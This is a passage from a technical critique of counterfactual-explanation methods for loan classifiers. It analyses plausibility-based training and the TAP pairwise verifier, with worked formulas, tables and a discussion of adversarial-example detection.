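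The cost to applicants is measured as the sum of the changes in all features, which may have little to do with the time or money those changes require. The average cost over all nine data sets fell by 18 per cent when a feature was fixed and rose by 2 per cent when none was. Altmeyer and colleagues write that costs fell for most data sets in the second case, but their figures show a fall in only four of the nine.

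The averages also include only valid counterfactuals. If three applicants need changes of size 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3. If the search then fails for the third, the average falls to 1.5, although nobody needs a smaller change. This could account for part of the 27 per cent reduction for credit card clients, since the search failed for 28 per cent of them after the new training. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that a longer search would find more valid counterfactuals, and that adversarial ones requiring only small changes should disappear. They may be right on both points, but they did not check which of the lost counterfactuals were adversarial.

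The gain in robustness was clearer. When attacks changed each feature by up to 0.1, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped almost to zero on some data sets, while the network trained with the new method kept much more of its accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network owed its higher accuracy there to "meaningless associations in the data". But these associations also held in the test data, so they helped predict the outcome for ordinary applicants. A model that discards them may be more robust but worse at estimating y(x).

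Adversarial training may account for some of the plausibility gains. Adding only the third term to the ordinary loss improved plausibility considerably on the real tabular data sets. On the two lending data sets, the full method's counterfactuals were no more plausible than those from a version missing one term, though the full method was the most robust.

The method also slows training because every round includes thousands of searches. Starting it halfway through training still gave the desired improvements on artificial data. The software is public, but its developer says in JuliaCon's *Teaching Opaque Machine Learning Models Plausible and Actionable Explanations* (2026) that its speed and documentation need work.

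### Why a plausible counterfactual can still be wrong

Both plausibility measures compare a counterfactual with people who repaid and leave out those who defaulted. The true class probability depends on both groups:

y(x′) = P(x′ | repaid) · P(repaid) / P(x′)

Plausibility is meant to capture P(x′ | repaid), the share of good borrowers who have features x′. P(x′) is the share of all borrowers who have them.

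Suppose a lender's past borrowers include two types of applicant. Of the first type, 30 repaid and 70 defaulted. Of the second, 20 repaid and 5 defaulted. The first type is more common among borrowers who repaid, so advice that moved someone to it would look more plausible. But it would be much worse advice, because only 30 per cent of the first type repaid, compared with 80 per cent of the second.

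The ordinary classification loss does use the defaulters, so a well-trained model should give the first type a low score. If the model gets this wrong, checking plausibility won't reveal the error. Resemblance to real cases in the target class is better evidence of the real outcome where the classes barely overlap, as with handwritten digits, than in lending, where borrowers with the same features often have different outcomes.

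In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) also treat a counterfactual's plausibility as separate from its correct label. They trained new classifiers on plausible counterfactuals labelled with the target class, which they regard as the wrong label. These classifiers still assigned unaltered inputs to their correct classes. The changes therefore probably included features that really predict the target class, even if they didn't turn the input into a member of it.

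Change C, switching to a mailing address in a rich district, would pass even a perfect test of plausibility, because many people with such an address did repay. A lender could mark the address as fixed, but only if it already suspected that renting a P.O. box doesn't help anyone repay. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that other features can carry the same information as a fixed one.

Altmeyer and colleagues could have estimated y(x′) from the repayment rate of held-out borrowers with similar features, where there were enough of them. They did not, so their results don't show whether the share of adversarial counterfactuals fell.

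Training can include a check on whether each counterfactual's true class has changed. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a "teacher" that accepts or discards each counterfactual before the classifier learns from it. The teacher is usually an oracle trained on data without the misleading correlation, but in some experiments it is a person who sees the original and altered images side by side. As a control, the researchers also used a teacher that decided at random, to check that any improvement came from the feedback and not just from more training images. A lender would find it hard to provide either the oracle or the human teacher, because its records contain the misleading correlations and a loan officer can't tell from an altered application whether the applicant would repay.

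## A classifier that compares the original and the changed input

A loan officer can't judge by eye whether a changed application is really better, so Friedbaum and colleagues train a second classifier to compare the changed application with the original. They train it on the same records as the model. If the two classifiers disagree about a change, the lender doesn't recommend it. A change that passes is a trustworthy actionable perturbation (TAP), where a perturbation is any change to the input. Friedbaum and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

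They call modifications adversarial if the classifier is far less accurate on the modified inputs than on the originals. Change B, which reduces the loan by a few marks, fits this definition because the classifier's error rises from zero to 0.55.

### Feasible changes, real costs and goals

TAP partly ensures that a counterfactual describes a possible world, as Wachter and colleagues wanted. Its actionable set A(x) contains every modification of x that is feasible in the real world. For a loan applicant, the set might allow any loan amount and term but keep age and credit score fixed.

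In principle, a lender can also use the actionable set to require that age increase when someone earns a degree, and to limit advice to changes in features that cause repayment. The search algorithm that Friedbaum and colleagues describe gives each feature only a lower and an upper bound, so it can't link a degree to age.

A cost function d_X(x, x′) replaces the usual distance between records. It measures what the change requires of the person, in a unit such as money, years or staff hours, and it can be negative if the new option requires less than the old one. For categories such as educational degrees, it uses a table with a value for each move from one category to another. Going from a high school diploma to a bachelor's degree has a value of 4, the expected number of years, and going from a bachelor's to a master's has a value of 2. Losing a degree is impossible, so it gets a value of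 1,000 to make the search avoid it.

The target set T contains all the class probabilities that the person would accept. It can require a probability of at least p for the desirable classes, at most q for the undesirable ones, or both. A lender with a threshold of 50 per cent might approve an applicant with a 51 per cent chance of repaying, but an applicant who worries about default may prefer to aim for 80 per cent.

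To measure how far a probability y is from the target set, Friedbaum and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They take the divergence to the nearest member of the set. With two classes and a target of at least p, the distance is zero if y is p or more. Otherwise it is

d_Y(y, T) = y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − p)]

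The table gives this distance for a target of 0.80.

| Probability of repaying | Distance to the target set |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.007 |
| 0.80 or more | 0 |

A change that raises the applicant from 0.30 to 0.45 removes about half of the distance without flipping the decision. On this scale, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.34, so accepting 0.5 as close enough means accepting an increase of four percentage points.

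A change x′ is a TAP if it belongs to A(x), stays within a budget ε, and brings the true class probability y(x′) within a tolerance δ of the target set. The definition uses y rather than the model score, so change B is not a TAP for any demanding goal.

Change C, the mailing address in a rich district, meets the definition for a target of 0.70, because y(x′) describes people who already have such an address. Only an actionable set that excludes the address would rule it out.

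### The search

Because nobody knows y(x′), the first step of the method uses the model score instead. It looks for the x′ in A(x) that minimises

d_Y(M(x′), T) + λ d_X(x, x′)

This has the same form as Wachter's search and most adversarial attacks. The cost function and target set can make the advice easier to follow and more useful, but they add no information about whether the model is right at x′.

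Once the score reaches the target set, the first term is zero, so raising the score further doesn't improve the objective. A larger λ gives smaller changes but leaves the score further from the target. The user adjusts λ until the change is small enough or the score is close enough to the target, or tries several values and lets the applicant choose among the results.

The search follows the gradient, which the program sets to zero for fixed features. A large penalty discourages values outside the bounds. During the search, a categorical feature can be a mix of categories, such as an education that is half a bachelor's degree and half a master's. A second penalty keeps these shares adding up to 1. At the end, the program picks the category with the largest share, then recalculates the cost and the distance.

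This only works if M is differentiable, so Friedbaum and colleagues used neural networks, although they regard gradient-boosted trees as the state of the art for tabular data. The second classifier could still be an ensemble of trees, because the search doesn't use its gradient.

### Training a classifier on pairs

Many researchers have tried to detect adversarial examples from the altered input alone, without finding a satisfactory solution. Friedbaum and colleagues point out that a lender checking a counterfactual has an advantage, because it also has the original application and knows exactly what changed. Their pairwise verifier V(x, x′) takes both inputs and estimates the probability that they belong to the same class.

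The training data come from the lender's existing records. A program forms every possible pair of past borrowers and labels each pair 1 if both repaid or both defaulted, and 0 if only one repaid. n records give n² pairs, counting both orders and each record's pair with itself, so 1,000 loans give a million pairs, but these still contain the outcomes of only 1,000 loans.

Friedbaum and colleagues gave V the same architecture as M, apart from doubling the number of inputs and changing the output.

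V learns from pairs of different people, so its output reflects whether two people's outcomes match, not whether a change would alter one person's outcome. If two borrowers have identical applications and each has a 0.30 chance of repaying, their outcomes match with probability 0.30² + 0.70² = 0.58. If one borrower makes a pointless change, the outcomes with and without it would nearly always match. No lender has records of both outcomes, because each loan has only one.

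### The discrepancy and its threshold

The model's scores also imply a probability that the two inputs belong to the same class. For k classes it is

M₁(x)M₁(x′) + M₂(x)M₂(x′) + … + M_k(x)M_k(x′)

Friedbaum and colleagues define Δ(x, x′) as the absolute difference between V(x, x′) and this sum. After an adversarial change, M's outputs imply that the classes probably differ, so the sum is small. If the change doesn't also cause an error in V, V still gives a high probability that the classes match.

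Change B raises the model score from 0.30 to 0.85, which implies a match probability of 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.36. The true class probability stays at 0.30, so a perfectly accurate V would give 0.58, and Δ is 0.22. The table shows all three changes, assuming V is exact.

| Change | Match probability implied by M | Exact V | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: halve the loan | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.008 |
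| B: trim the loan by a few marks | 0.360 | 0.580 | 0.220 |
| C: address in a rich district | 0.400 | 0.404 | 0.004 |

Change C has the lowest Δ of the three because M and V are both right about the people who already live in the rich district. Like an oracle, the check tests for model errors, not for whether a change causes the outcome. Friedbaum and colleagues treat causation as a separate problem and cite König and colleagues' work on recommending only changes that cause the outcome.

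The lender accepts a change if Δ is below a threshold γ. Friedbaum and colleagues are willing to reject 10 per cent of truly effective changes. To set γ, they calculate Δ for many pairs of test cases from different classes and choose γ so that 10 per cent of the pairs have a Δ above γ.

These pairs are an imperfect stand-in for effective changes. Two real borrowers usually differ in many features, including some that nobody can change, while a counterfactual alters only a few. Different outcomes also don't prove that two borrowers had different chances of repaying. Two borrowers who each have a 0.30 chance of repaying will have different outcomes 42 per cent of the time, and the method then counts the pair as an effective change. The rejection rate for real advice can therefore be well above or below 10 per cent.

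The procedure also doesn't limit the share of adversarial changes that pass. If M and V often disagree about ordinary pairs, γ has to be high for 90 per cent of those pairs to pass, and a higher γ also lets more adversarial changes pass.

### Why the check weakens near 0.50

Friedbaum and colleagues give no formula that links Δ to the size of the model's error, but with two classes one follows from their definitions. Suppose that V is exact and that the model is right about the original application, so M(x) = y(x). The match probability implied by M is then

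M(x)M(x′) + [1 − M(x)][1 − M(x′)] = [1 − M(x)] + [2M(x) − 1] M(x′)

The exact V has the same form, with y(x′) in place of M(x′):

V(x, x′) = [1 − M(x)] + [2M(x) − 1] y(x′)

Subtracting one from the other gives

Δ = |2M(x) − 1| · |M(x′) − y(x′)|

Δ equals the model's error at the new input times a factor that depends only on the original score. For change B, the factor is 0.40 and the error is 0.55, so Δ is again 0.22. In the next table, the error stays at 0.55 and the original score varies.

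| Original score | Factor | Δ for an error of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.055 |

At 0.50, the factor is zero and the check can't detect any error. If one borrower is as likely to repay as to default, the chance that another borrower has the same outcome is one half, whatever the other borrower is like.

Suppose γ is 0.15. For an applicant at 0.30, the check then misses every model error below 0.375. For example, if a change raises the score to 0.65 but leaves the true probability at 0.30, Δ is only 0.14, so the lender would recommend the change. For applicants above about 0.38, the check misses every adversarial change, because even a model score of 1 would not make the error large enough for Δ to reach γ.

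With an approval threshold of 0.50, the lender only just rejected applicants who scored between 0.38 and 0.50. These applicants need the smallest changes to get approved and are probably the most interested in advice.

A second classifier that estimates y(x′) directly doesn't have this weakness. If it were exact, comparing its output with M(x′) would reveal the whole error of 0.55 for every applicant. Using pairs is therefore worthwhile only if V makes fewer errors than such a classifier, or errors that have less in common with M's.

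Because Δ is an absolute difference, the check can also reject advice that is better than the model predicts. If a change raises the applicant's true probability from 0.30 to 0.95 but the model's score only to 0.55, Δ is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, which is above the assumed threshold. A lender could avoid this by rejecting a change only when V is higher than the match probability implied by M. If a rejected applicant's original score is accurate, V is higher only when the model overestimates the effect of the change.

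With more than two classes, the difference between V and the model's estimate is the sum of the errors at x′, each weighted by the original's probability of belonging to that class. Errors in classes the original is unlikely to belong to can therefore go unnoticed. For example, suppose a lender distinguishes default, late repayment and repayment on time, and an applicant is certain to default. The model predicts that a change gives them a 70 per cent chance of repaying on time and a 10 per cent chance of repaying late. If the real chances are 10 per cent on time and 70 per cent late, Δ is still zero, because only the error for default counts and the model is right that the chance of default is 20 per cent.

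### Errors at the original input

The two-class formula optimistically assumes that M is right about the original application. Friedbaum and colleagues measured expected calibration errors of between 7 and 21 percentage points for their networks on four data sets. This error is roughly the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

An error at the original input can make good advice look suspicious. Suppose the model predicts a probability of 0.30 for the applicant, but the true probability is 0.45. For change A, the exact V is then 0.45 × 0.78 + 0.55 × 0.22 = 0.472, while the value implied by the model is still 0.38. Δ rises from 0.008 to 0.092, although the model's prediction for the halved loan is no less accurate than before.

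Errors at both inputs can also cancel. A rise from 0.30 to 0.85 and a fall from 0.85 to 0.30 both give a match probability of 0.36, so Δ would be zero if the model predicted the rise and the truth were the fall. This can happen because V estimates only whether the two classes match, not which application is better, though such a large double error is unlikely.

### Whether the verifier shares the model's errors

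Friedbaum and colleagues expect attacks on M to fail against V because the two classifiers have different tasks, and they test this with deliberate attacks. But the tasks are closely related. V can determine whether two borrowers match by first estimating how likely each is to repay, which it learns from the same records as M. In the experiments with oracles, classifiers often accepted images altered for another classifier trained on the same data.

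If V shares part of M's error, Δ shrinks in proportion. For change B, M overestimates the probability of repayment by 0.55. If V behaves as if the true probability were 0.575, it shares half of this error, so its output is 0.47 instead of 0.58 and Δ falls from 0.22 to 0.11. If V shares the whole error, Δ is zero and the change passes. Friedbaum and colleagues mention that V could have a different architecture from M, which might reduce the shared error.

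V's training data also contains few pairs like those it has to check. Most training pairs contain two people who differ in many features, while the two versions of an application differ in only a few. The training pairs most similar to change B are those that pair a record with itself, which are always in the same class. A flexible verifier could learn from them that almost identical inputs always belong to the same class, and give a value near 1 instead of 0.58. It would then catch change B, but it would also tend to reject small changes that really help.

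When a change fails the check, Friedbaum and colleagues suggest running the search again with a lower λ, a more demanding target set or a random change to the starting point. The first two may lead to a more effective change, and the third may move the search away from the adversarial example.

Repeating the search also gives adversarial changes more chances to pass. Suppose V wrongly accepts 10 per cent of them. If every run returns an adversarial change and the runs are independent, the chance that V accepts at least one of five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A lender could limit the number of runs, or check the final result with another classifier that wasn't used to choose it.

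### The generalisation bound

Friedbaum and colleagues also offer a theoretical result, a bound of the type called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Such a bound limits, with high probability, the difference between a classifier's average loss on its training data and its average loss on new data. For the verifier, the bound on this difference is of the order

(k / √(n² − k²n))^(1/d)

where n is the number of records, k the number of classes and d the number of features. For 10,000 records, two classes and ten features, the expression is about 0.43. The actual bound multiplies this by an unspecified constant and adds a smaller term. To halve the value of 0.43, a lender would need about 2¹⁰ times as many records, or roughly ten million. The bound also limits only the difference between the two losses, so a verifier that does badly on its training pairs can satisfy it.

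The theorem assumes that the pairs are independent draws, but the training pairs overlap. If 5,000 of the 10,000 borrowers repaid and 5,000 defaulted, there are 25 million possible pairs of one who repaid and one who defaulted. Each borrower appears in 5,000 pairs, so one wrong label spoils 5,000 pairs. The proof in the appendix applies a standard bound for independent data to all 25 million pairs without correcting for the overlap.

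At most 5,000 of these pairs can be formed without using any borrower twice. With 5,000 in place of 25 million, the same formula gives about 0.65 instead of 0.43. A more careful proof might recover some of the difference, but the published one doesn't justify 0.43.

The proof also miscounts the pairs within a class. A class with n/k records has (n/k)² pairs, of which n/k match a record with itself. To exclude these, the appendix subtracts n instead of n/k. This hardly matters with two classes, but with 10,000 records in 100 classes it gives zero pairs per class instead of 9,900.

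Friedbaum and colleagues conclude from their formula that the number of records, n, must be much larger than k², where k is the number of classes. They contrast this with ordinary bounds, in which the number of classes has only a mild effect. With the correct count, the square root becomes √(n² − kn), so n only has to exceed k. Their advice to increase the training data at a rate of √k as classes are added doesn't follow from either version.

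The loss in the theorem causes another difficulty because it gives pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes equal total weight. With two classes, a verifier that minimises this loss estimates match probabilities for a population in which half of all borrowers repay. If 70 per cent actually repay, this verifier assigns a match probability of 0.74 to two identical applications that each have a 0.30 chance of repayment. A perfect model trained on the real proportions implies 0.58, so Δ is 0.16 even though neither classifier is wrong. A lender can avoid this by weighting the classes the same way for both classifiers.

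Even a corrected bound would apply only to pairs drawn at random from the lender's population. The search in the first step instead picks inputs with high model scores, including some in regions where the score is wrong and there are hardly any real applicants. If one random pair in 10,000 involved such a region, V could be wrong about all of these pairs and its average loss would barely change.

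## The pairwise check on income, bar exam, diabetes and credit data

Friedbaum and colleagues tested their method on four public data sets. In one comparison on income data, the verifier V removed 18 per cent of the apparent successes from their own search and 38 per cent of those from Wachter's. They take these losses as proof that counterfactuals need checking. But nobody knew the true class probability of any changed record, so some of the rejected changes may have been good advice.

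### Data, costs and methods

| Data set | Desired outcome | Target | What a person can change | Unit of cost | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 | At least 90% | Education, weekly hours, type of job and employer | Years of education | 80% |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | At least 85% | Law school grades, region of the exam | Standard deviations of grades | 77% |
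| Diabetes | No diabetes | At most 25% risk | Weight, health habits, healthcare, education, income | Points of body mass index (BMI) | 75% |
| German Credit | Repaying the loan | At least 80% | Size and length of the loan, money in accounts, telephone | German marks | 75% |

The Adult data come from the 1994 US census. The law data cover more than 20,000 students, the diabetes data 250,000 people who answered a telephone survey, and the credit data 1,000 loan applications. Friedbaum and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of each data set, used another 10 per cent to decide when to stop training, and searched for changes that would flip the network's decisions about people in the last 10 per cent.

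The cost functions measure different kinds of changes on one scale. On Adult, moving to another type of employer counts as much as a year of education. Changing weekly hours by h counts as h²/10, so three extra hours count as 0.9 and sixteen as 25.6. On the law data, taking the exam in a neighbouring region counts as much as raising one's grades by a standard deviation. On the diabetes data, starting regular exercise counts as much as losing one BMI point. On the credit data, getting a telephone costs 50 marks and closing an empty account costs nothing.

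The published details are not entirely consistent, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose which values to use. The Adult target is 90 per cent in the main text and 80 per cent in the appendix. The text assigns one year to any change of occupation, but the cost matrix assigns up to four.

The TAP search was compared with Wachter's search, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DiCE (Mothilal et al., 2020), which returns several different counterfactuals. TAP, Wachter's search and DiCE were restricted by limits on what a person can change. The attack could alter anything, including age, and did not have to produce a valid record.

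The advice for one law student illustrates the difference. A TAP requiring little effort was to raise grades by 0.2 standard deviations and take the exam in the Great Lakes region instead of the Far West, for a gain of 11 percentage points. A more demanding TAP had a gain of 34 points. A counterfactual involved an enormous rise in grades and a move across the country, for a gain of 51 points and a 95 per cent chance of passing, well above the target of 85. All these gains are the model's estimates.

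### Success rates before and after verification

The table gives the percentage of people whom each method brought close enough to the target within a maximum cost. The first number is the rate before verification, and the second is the rate after.

| Data set and maximum cost | TAP | Wachter's search | DiCE | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 6 | 34 → 31 | 7.8 → 6 | 17 → 12 | 7.5 → 0 |
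| Adult, 12 | 76 → 62 | 71 → 44 | 69 → 49 | 7.5 → 0 |
| Adult, 18 | 81 → 67 | 78 → 45 | 78 → 59 | 7.5 → 0 |
| Law, 2 | 78 → 75 | 51 → 48 | 39 → 38 | 90 → 0 |
| Law, 4 | 99 → 99 | 95 → 91 | 93 → 92 | 98 → 0 |
| Law, 6 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 95 | 100 → 98 | 99 → 0 |
| Diabetes, 4 | 93 → 56 | 14 → 8.1 | 21 → 14 | 0 → 0 |
| Diabetes, 8 | 95 → 59 | 47 → 29 | 55 → 37 | 0 → 0 |
| Diabetes, 12 | 98 → 62 | 64 → 35 | 71 → 47 | 0 → 0 |
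| Credit, 0 | 73 → 58 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3.8 → 0 |
| Credit, 3,500 | 100 → 81 | 62 → 42 | 46 → 35 | 31 → 0 |
| Credit, 7,000 | 100 → 85 | 81 → 58 | 77 → 58 | 31 → 0 |

TAP has the highest rate after verification in every row. However, the table measures cost with the function that TAP minimises and the other methods do not use, which gives TAP an advantage unrelated to whether the predictions are true. In an example from the Adult data, a counterfactual suggested 16 more hours of work a week. That change alone has a cost of 25.6, more than any of the three budgets.

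The law results point to another advantage of TAP. Verification lowers its success rate by three points at a maximum cost of 2 but makes no visible difference at 4, so some people whose lower-cost change failed must have had a higher-cost one that passed. If TAP could offer several candidates where Wachter's search offered one, the drop in its success rate understates the share of its changes that V rejected.

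The credit results are based on very few people. A tenth of the data is 100 applications, and every percentage in the credit rows matches a whole number of people out of 26, which is a plausible number of rejected applicants. If 26 is right, verification at 7,000 marks reduced the number of successes by four for TAP, six for Wachter's search and five for DiCE.

### The tolerance of 0.5

A change counts as a success in the table if the model's score is within a distance of 0.5 of the target. Friedbaum and colleagues do not convert this distance into a probability. The next table gives the conversion, using their formula and assuming natural logarithms.

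| Data set | Target | Enough to count as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | At least 90% chance of a high income | About 50% |
| Law | At least 85% chance of passing | About 41% |
| Diabetes | At most 25% risk of diabetes | About 73% risk |
| German Credit | At least 80% chance of repaying | About 34% |

With logarithms to base 2, the bar would be somewhat higher, at 58 per cent for Adult and 42 per cent for credit.

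On three of the data sets, a person can meet this bar while the model still predicts the bad outcome. A loan applicant with a score of 0.40 is below an approval threshold of 0.50 but already within the tolerance, and so is someone with a predicted diabetes risk of 60 per cent. The law student in the example seems to be such a case. If a gain of 51 points took the student to 95 per cent, the student started at 44 per cent, above the bar of 41.

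The results don't include the success rate for making no changes, so it's unclear how much of TAP's lead at low cost comes from people who started inside the tolerance. A method that must flip the decision also usually has a higher cost than one that can stop earlier. When Friedbaum and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, which required reaching the full target, counterfactuals did better than TAP in some comparisons at very high cost.

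The tolerance may also explain why the Carlini-Wagner attack appears to fail on Adult. The attack moves a record just past the decision boundary. A score of 0.50 lies 0.511 from a 90 per cent target, so an attack can flip the decision and still land just outside the tolerance. On the law data, the same score lies only 0.34 from the target, and the attack succeeds for nearly everyone. This pattern fits a 90 per cent target for Adult better than the 80 per cent given in the appendix.

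Poor calibration adds to the uncertainty. The credit model's predicted probabilities were off by 21 percentage points on average, so a score of 0.34 is an unreliable estimate of how often such applicants repay.

### Reading the rejections

On Adult at a cost of 12, V removed 14 of the 76 apparent TAP successes per hundred people. Very different mixtures of good and bad advice could produce these numbers, even if V rejects a tenth of the genuine improvements, as Friedbaum and colleagues intended.

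| Case | Genuine | Adversarial | Genuine rejected | Adversarial rejected | Adversarial accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V catches most errors | 66 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| V misses most errors | 36 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 30 |

Both cases leave 62 successes, but about 5 per cent of the accepted changes are adversarial in the first case and nearly half are in the second.

The rate of one tenth is itself doubtful. Friedbaum and colleagues set the threshold γ on pairs of real people with different outcomes. If it also rejected a tenth of all good changes, V should have removed about ten of every hundred good TAPs on the law data, yet at a cost of 6 the rate stays at 100 per cent. Other candidates could have replaced the rejected ones, but DiCE loses only two points there and Wachter's search four. The threshold evidently rejected a smaller share of these changes than of the pairs used to set it.

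Comparisons between data sets are also hard to interpret. V removed 40 per cent of TAP's successes on the diabetes data at a cost of 4, and almost none on the law data. The diabetes model may have more errors for a search to exploit. Alternatively, M and V may have mostly agreed about ordinary pairs in the diabetes data, which would make γ low and lead V to reject changes for small discrepancies. Friedbaum and colleagues report neither γ nor the accuracy of V, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

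Within one data set, the threshold is the same for all methods, which makes the comparison more useful. At the highest cost, Wachter's search lost a larger share of its successes than TAP on all four data sets. DiCE did too on three of them, but on diabetes it lost 34 per cent and TAP lost 37. Wachter's search may exploit more errors, or it may just produce higher scores. A change that raises a score to 0.95 can involve a larger error than a change that raises it to 0.55, and V is more likely to detect a large error.

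The credit data probably contain a case of bad advice that passes the check. At zero cost, TAP brought 73 per cent of applicants within the tolerance, which Friedbaum and colleagues attribute to closing empty accounts. Closing an empty account is unlikely to help anyone repay a loan. The model may favour applicants without an account because some of them keep their savings at another bank. V was trained on the same records and would have learned the same pattern, and the rate was still 58 per cent after verification. Closing an empty account looks like change C, the address in a rich district.

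### Why the verifier caught every attack

V rejected every Carlini-Wagner example, and Friedbaum and colleagues conclude that it "does indeed eliminate inputs that fool the classifier". But two of the four data sets provide little or no evidence for this. On the diabetes data, no attack counted as a success before verification, so V had nothing to remove. On the credit data, there were probably eight successes, and even if V missed a quarter of such attacks, it would have a one in ten chance of catching all eight. The main test is the bar exam data, where attacks succeeded for up to 99 per cent of people before verification.

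Even there, the result is better than the theory allows. When the counterfactual's score is 0.50, the match probability implied by M is always 0.50, whatever the original score was. If an applicant's original score of 0.30 is accurate and the attack leaves the true probability unchanged, an exact verifier would give 0.58, so Δ would be 0.08. For an applicant at 0.45, Δ would be 0.005. Thresholds that let 90 per cent of ordinary pairs pass would probably allow many discrepancies this small.

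V must therefore have given much higher match probabilities than an exact verifier would, perhaps because its training included pairs of a record with itself. That would catch the attack's small changes, but not a counterfactual that alters the loan by thousands of marks and is still wrong.

The format of the attacked records is another possible reason. The attack could produce a person with a third of a master's degree, or a student who takes the exam partly in New England. V was not trained on such records, so its output for them could be almost anything. A simple validity check could reject them without a second neural network. A more informative test would restrict the attack to valid records and to features that people can change, as Friedbaum and colleagues did for the other methods.

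### The record of detectors

The attack also targeted only M and used no information about V. Detectors of adversarial examples have often appeared effective under such conditions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors and found that adversarial inputs lacked the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to them. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker was unaware of them. An attacker who knows about a detector can search for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector.

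Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason for this poor record. Suppose a detector accepts ordinary inputs and rejects every misclassified input within a distance ε of one. Its owner can turn it into a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2:

1. Take a suspicious input and search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts.
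2. Give the suspicious input the class of whatever the search finds.

If someone made the suspicious input by altering an ordinary one by at most ε/2, the search will find something, because the ordinary input is within the search range. Anything it finds is at most ε from the ordinary input, so the detector would have rejected it if its class were wrong. The search takes far too long to be practical, but it shows that a reliable detector can in principle be turned into a robust classifier. Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, which is a reason to doubt those claims.

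The proof doesn't cover V directly, because V also sees the original input. But for two classes, a similar argument is even shorter. If V is exact, a lender who knows y(x) can recover the true class probability of the changed application, unless y(x) is exactly 0.50:

y(x′) = [V(x, x′) − 1 + y(x)] / [2y(x) − 1]

With y(x) = 0.30 and V = 0.58, the result is y(x′) = (0.58 − 0.70)/(−0.40) = 0.30. A lender could therefore use a verifier that was accurate on changed applications to recover those applications' true repayment probabilities, which M estimated incorrectly. Including the original application identifies what changed, but it adds no data about people with the new features.

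### Searching until the verifier accepts

A lender who gives advice can get a bad suggestion past V by accident, because the TAP procedure searches again after each failed check. The applicants who need the most attempts are often those for whom no good change exists.

Suppose that 80 of 100 rejected applicants can make a real improvement, and the search always finds it. For the other 20, the search finds only adversarial changes. On each attempt, V accepts 90 per cent of the real improvements and 10 per cent of the adversarial changes, independently of earlier attempts.

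| Attempts allowed | Genuine changes accepted | Adversarial changes accepted | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 5 | 80 | 8 | 9% |
| No limit | 80 | 20 | 20% |

V is equally accurate in all three rows. With no limit, every applicant eventually receives advice, and the check has removed nothing.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help or harm. If V is consistently right about a region, slightly different searches that return to it will keep failing. But the adjustments may instead move the search to a region where M and V are both wrong. Two of the adjustments that Friedbaum and colleagues suggest, lowering the weight on the cost term and setting a more demanding target, also push the search towards higher scores and larger changes, where there may be fewer real applicants to learn from.

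The procedure doesn't use V's gradient, so it is a weaker search than a deliberate attack on both classifiers, but it still selects for advice that V approves. An error rate measured on first attempts therefore doesn't apply to advice that passed on the fifth attempt, and a lender should count how many attempts each piece of advice took.

### Later work on the pairwise model

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments, but the original researchers have extended the pairwise model. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification via Collisions* (Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon, 2024; revised March 2026) uses the model to measure how hard classes are to tell apart.

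A class collision occurs when two cases have the same features but belong to different classes, such as two patients with identical symptoms and different diseases. The collision matrix S records how often this would happen. Its entry S_ij is the probability that, if someone again observed the features of a random member of class i, the new case would belong to class j. Identical patients are too rare for anyone to estimate S by counting collisions. Instead, averaging V's estimates of how often members of each pair of classes match gives the matrix SSᵀ. Only one S fits this matrix if the classes are equally common and a case with the features of any class usually belongs to that class.

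The same model can then estimate the class probabilities of a single input by comparing it with members of every class. For loans, this suggests a better check than comparing a changed application only with the original. Suppose that people with the features of a typical good borrower repay 80 per cent of the time, and people with the features of a typical defaulter 20 per cent. After change B, the loan trimmed by a few marks, the true probability is still 0.30. An exact V would then match the changed application with good borrowers at an average rate of

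0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38

The model's score of 0.85 implies a rate of 0.71. The gap of 0.33 is larger than the Δ of 0.22 from the original check, and it doesn't shrink for applicants who started near 0.50. Using this gap would let the check detect adversarial changes for applicants whom the lender only just rejected, but it would not help if V made the same error as the model about the changed application.

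Friedbaum and colleagues also warn that classifiers are usually trained for accuracy, so M(x) may be far from y(x) even on ordinary data. This may be why V rejected some of the changes in the earlier experiments.

They report that, in tests that include artificial data, their estimates of class probabilities beat those from calibrated models and from Bayesian ensembles, which combine many networks to represent uncertainty. But they describe checking modified inputs as a separate task, and accuracy on ordinary cases does not guarantee accuracy on inputs that a search has picked for their high scores.

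### A test with known probabilities

A researcher could also test the check itself on artificial data. They could write a formula for y(x), for instance one in which repayment depends on income, loan size and term, and generate 10,000 applications with outcomes drawn from it. They would give M and V only the applications and outcomes. After each search, they could compute y(x′) exactly and compare it with y(x).

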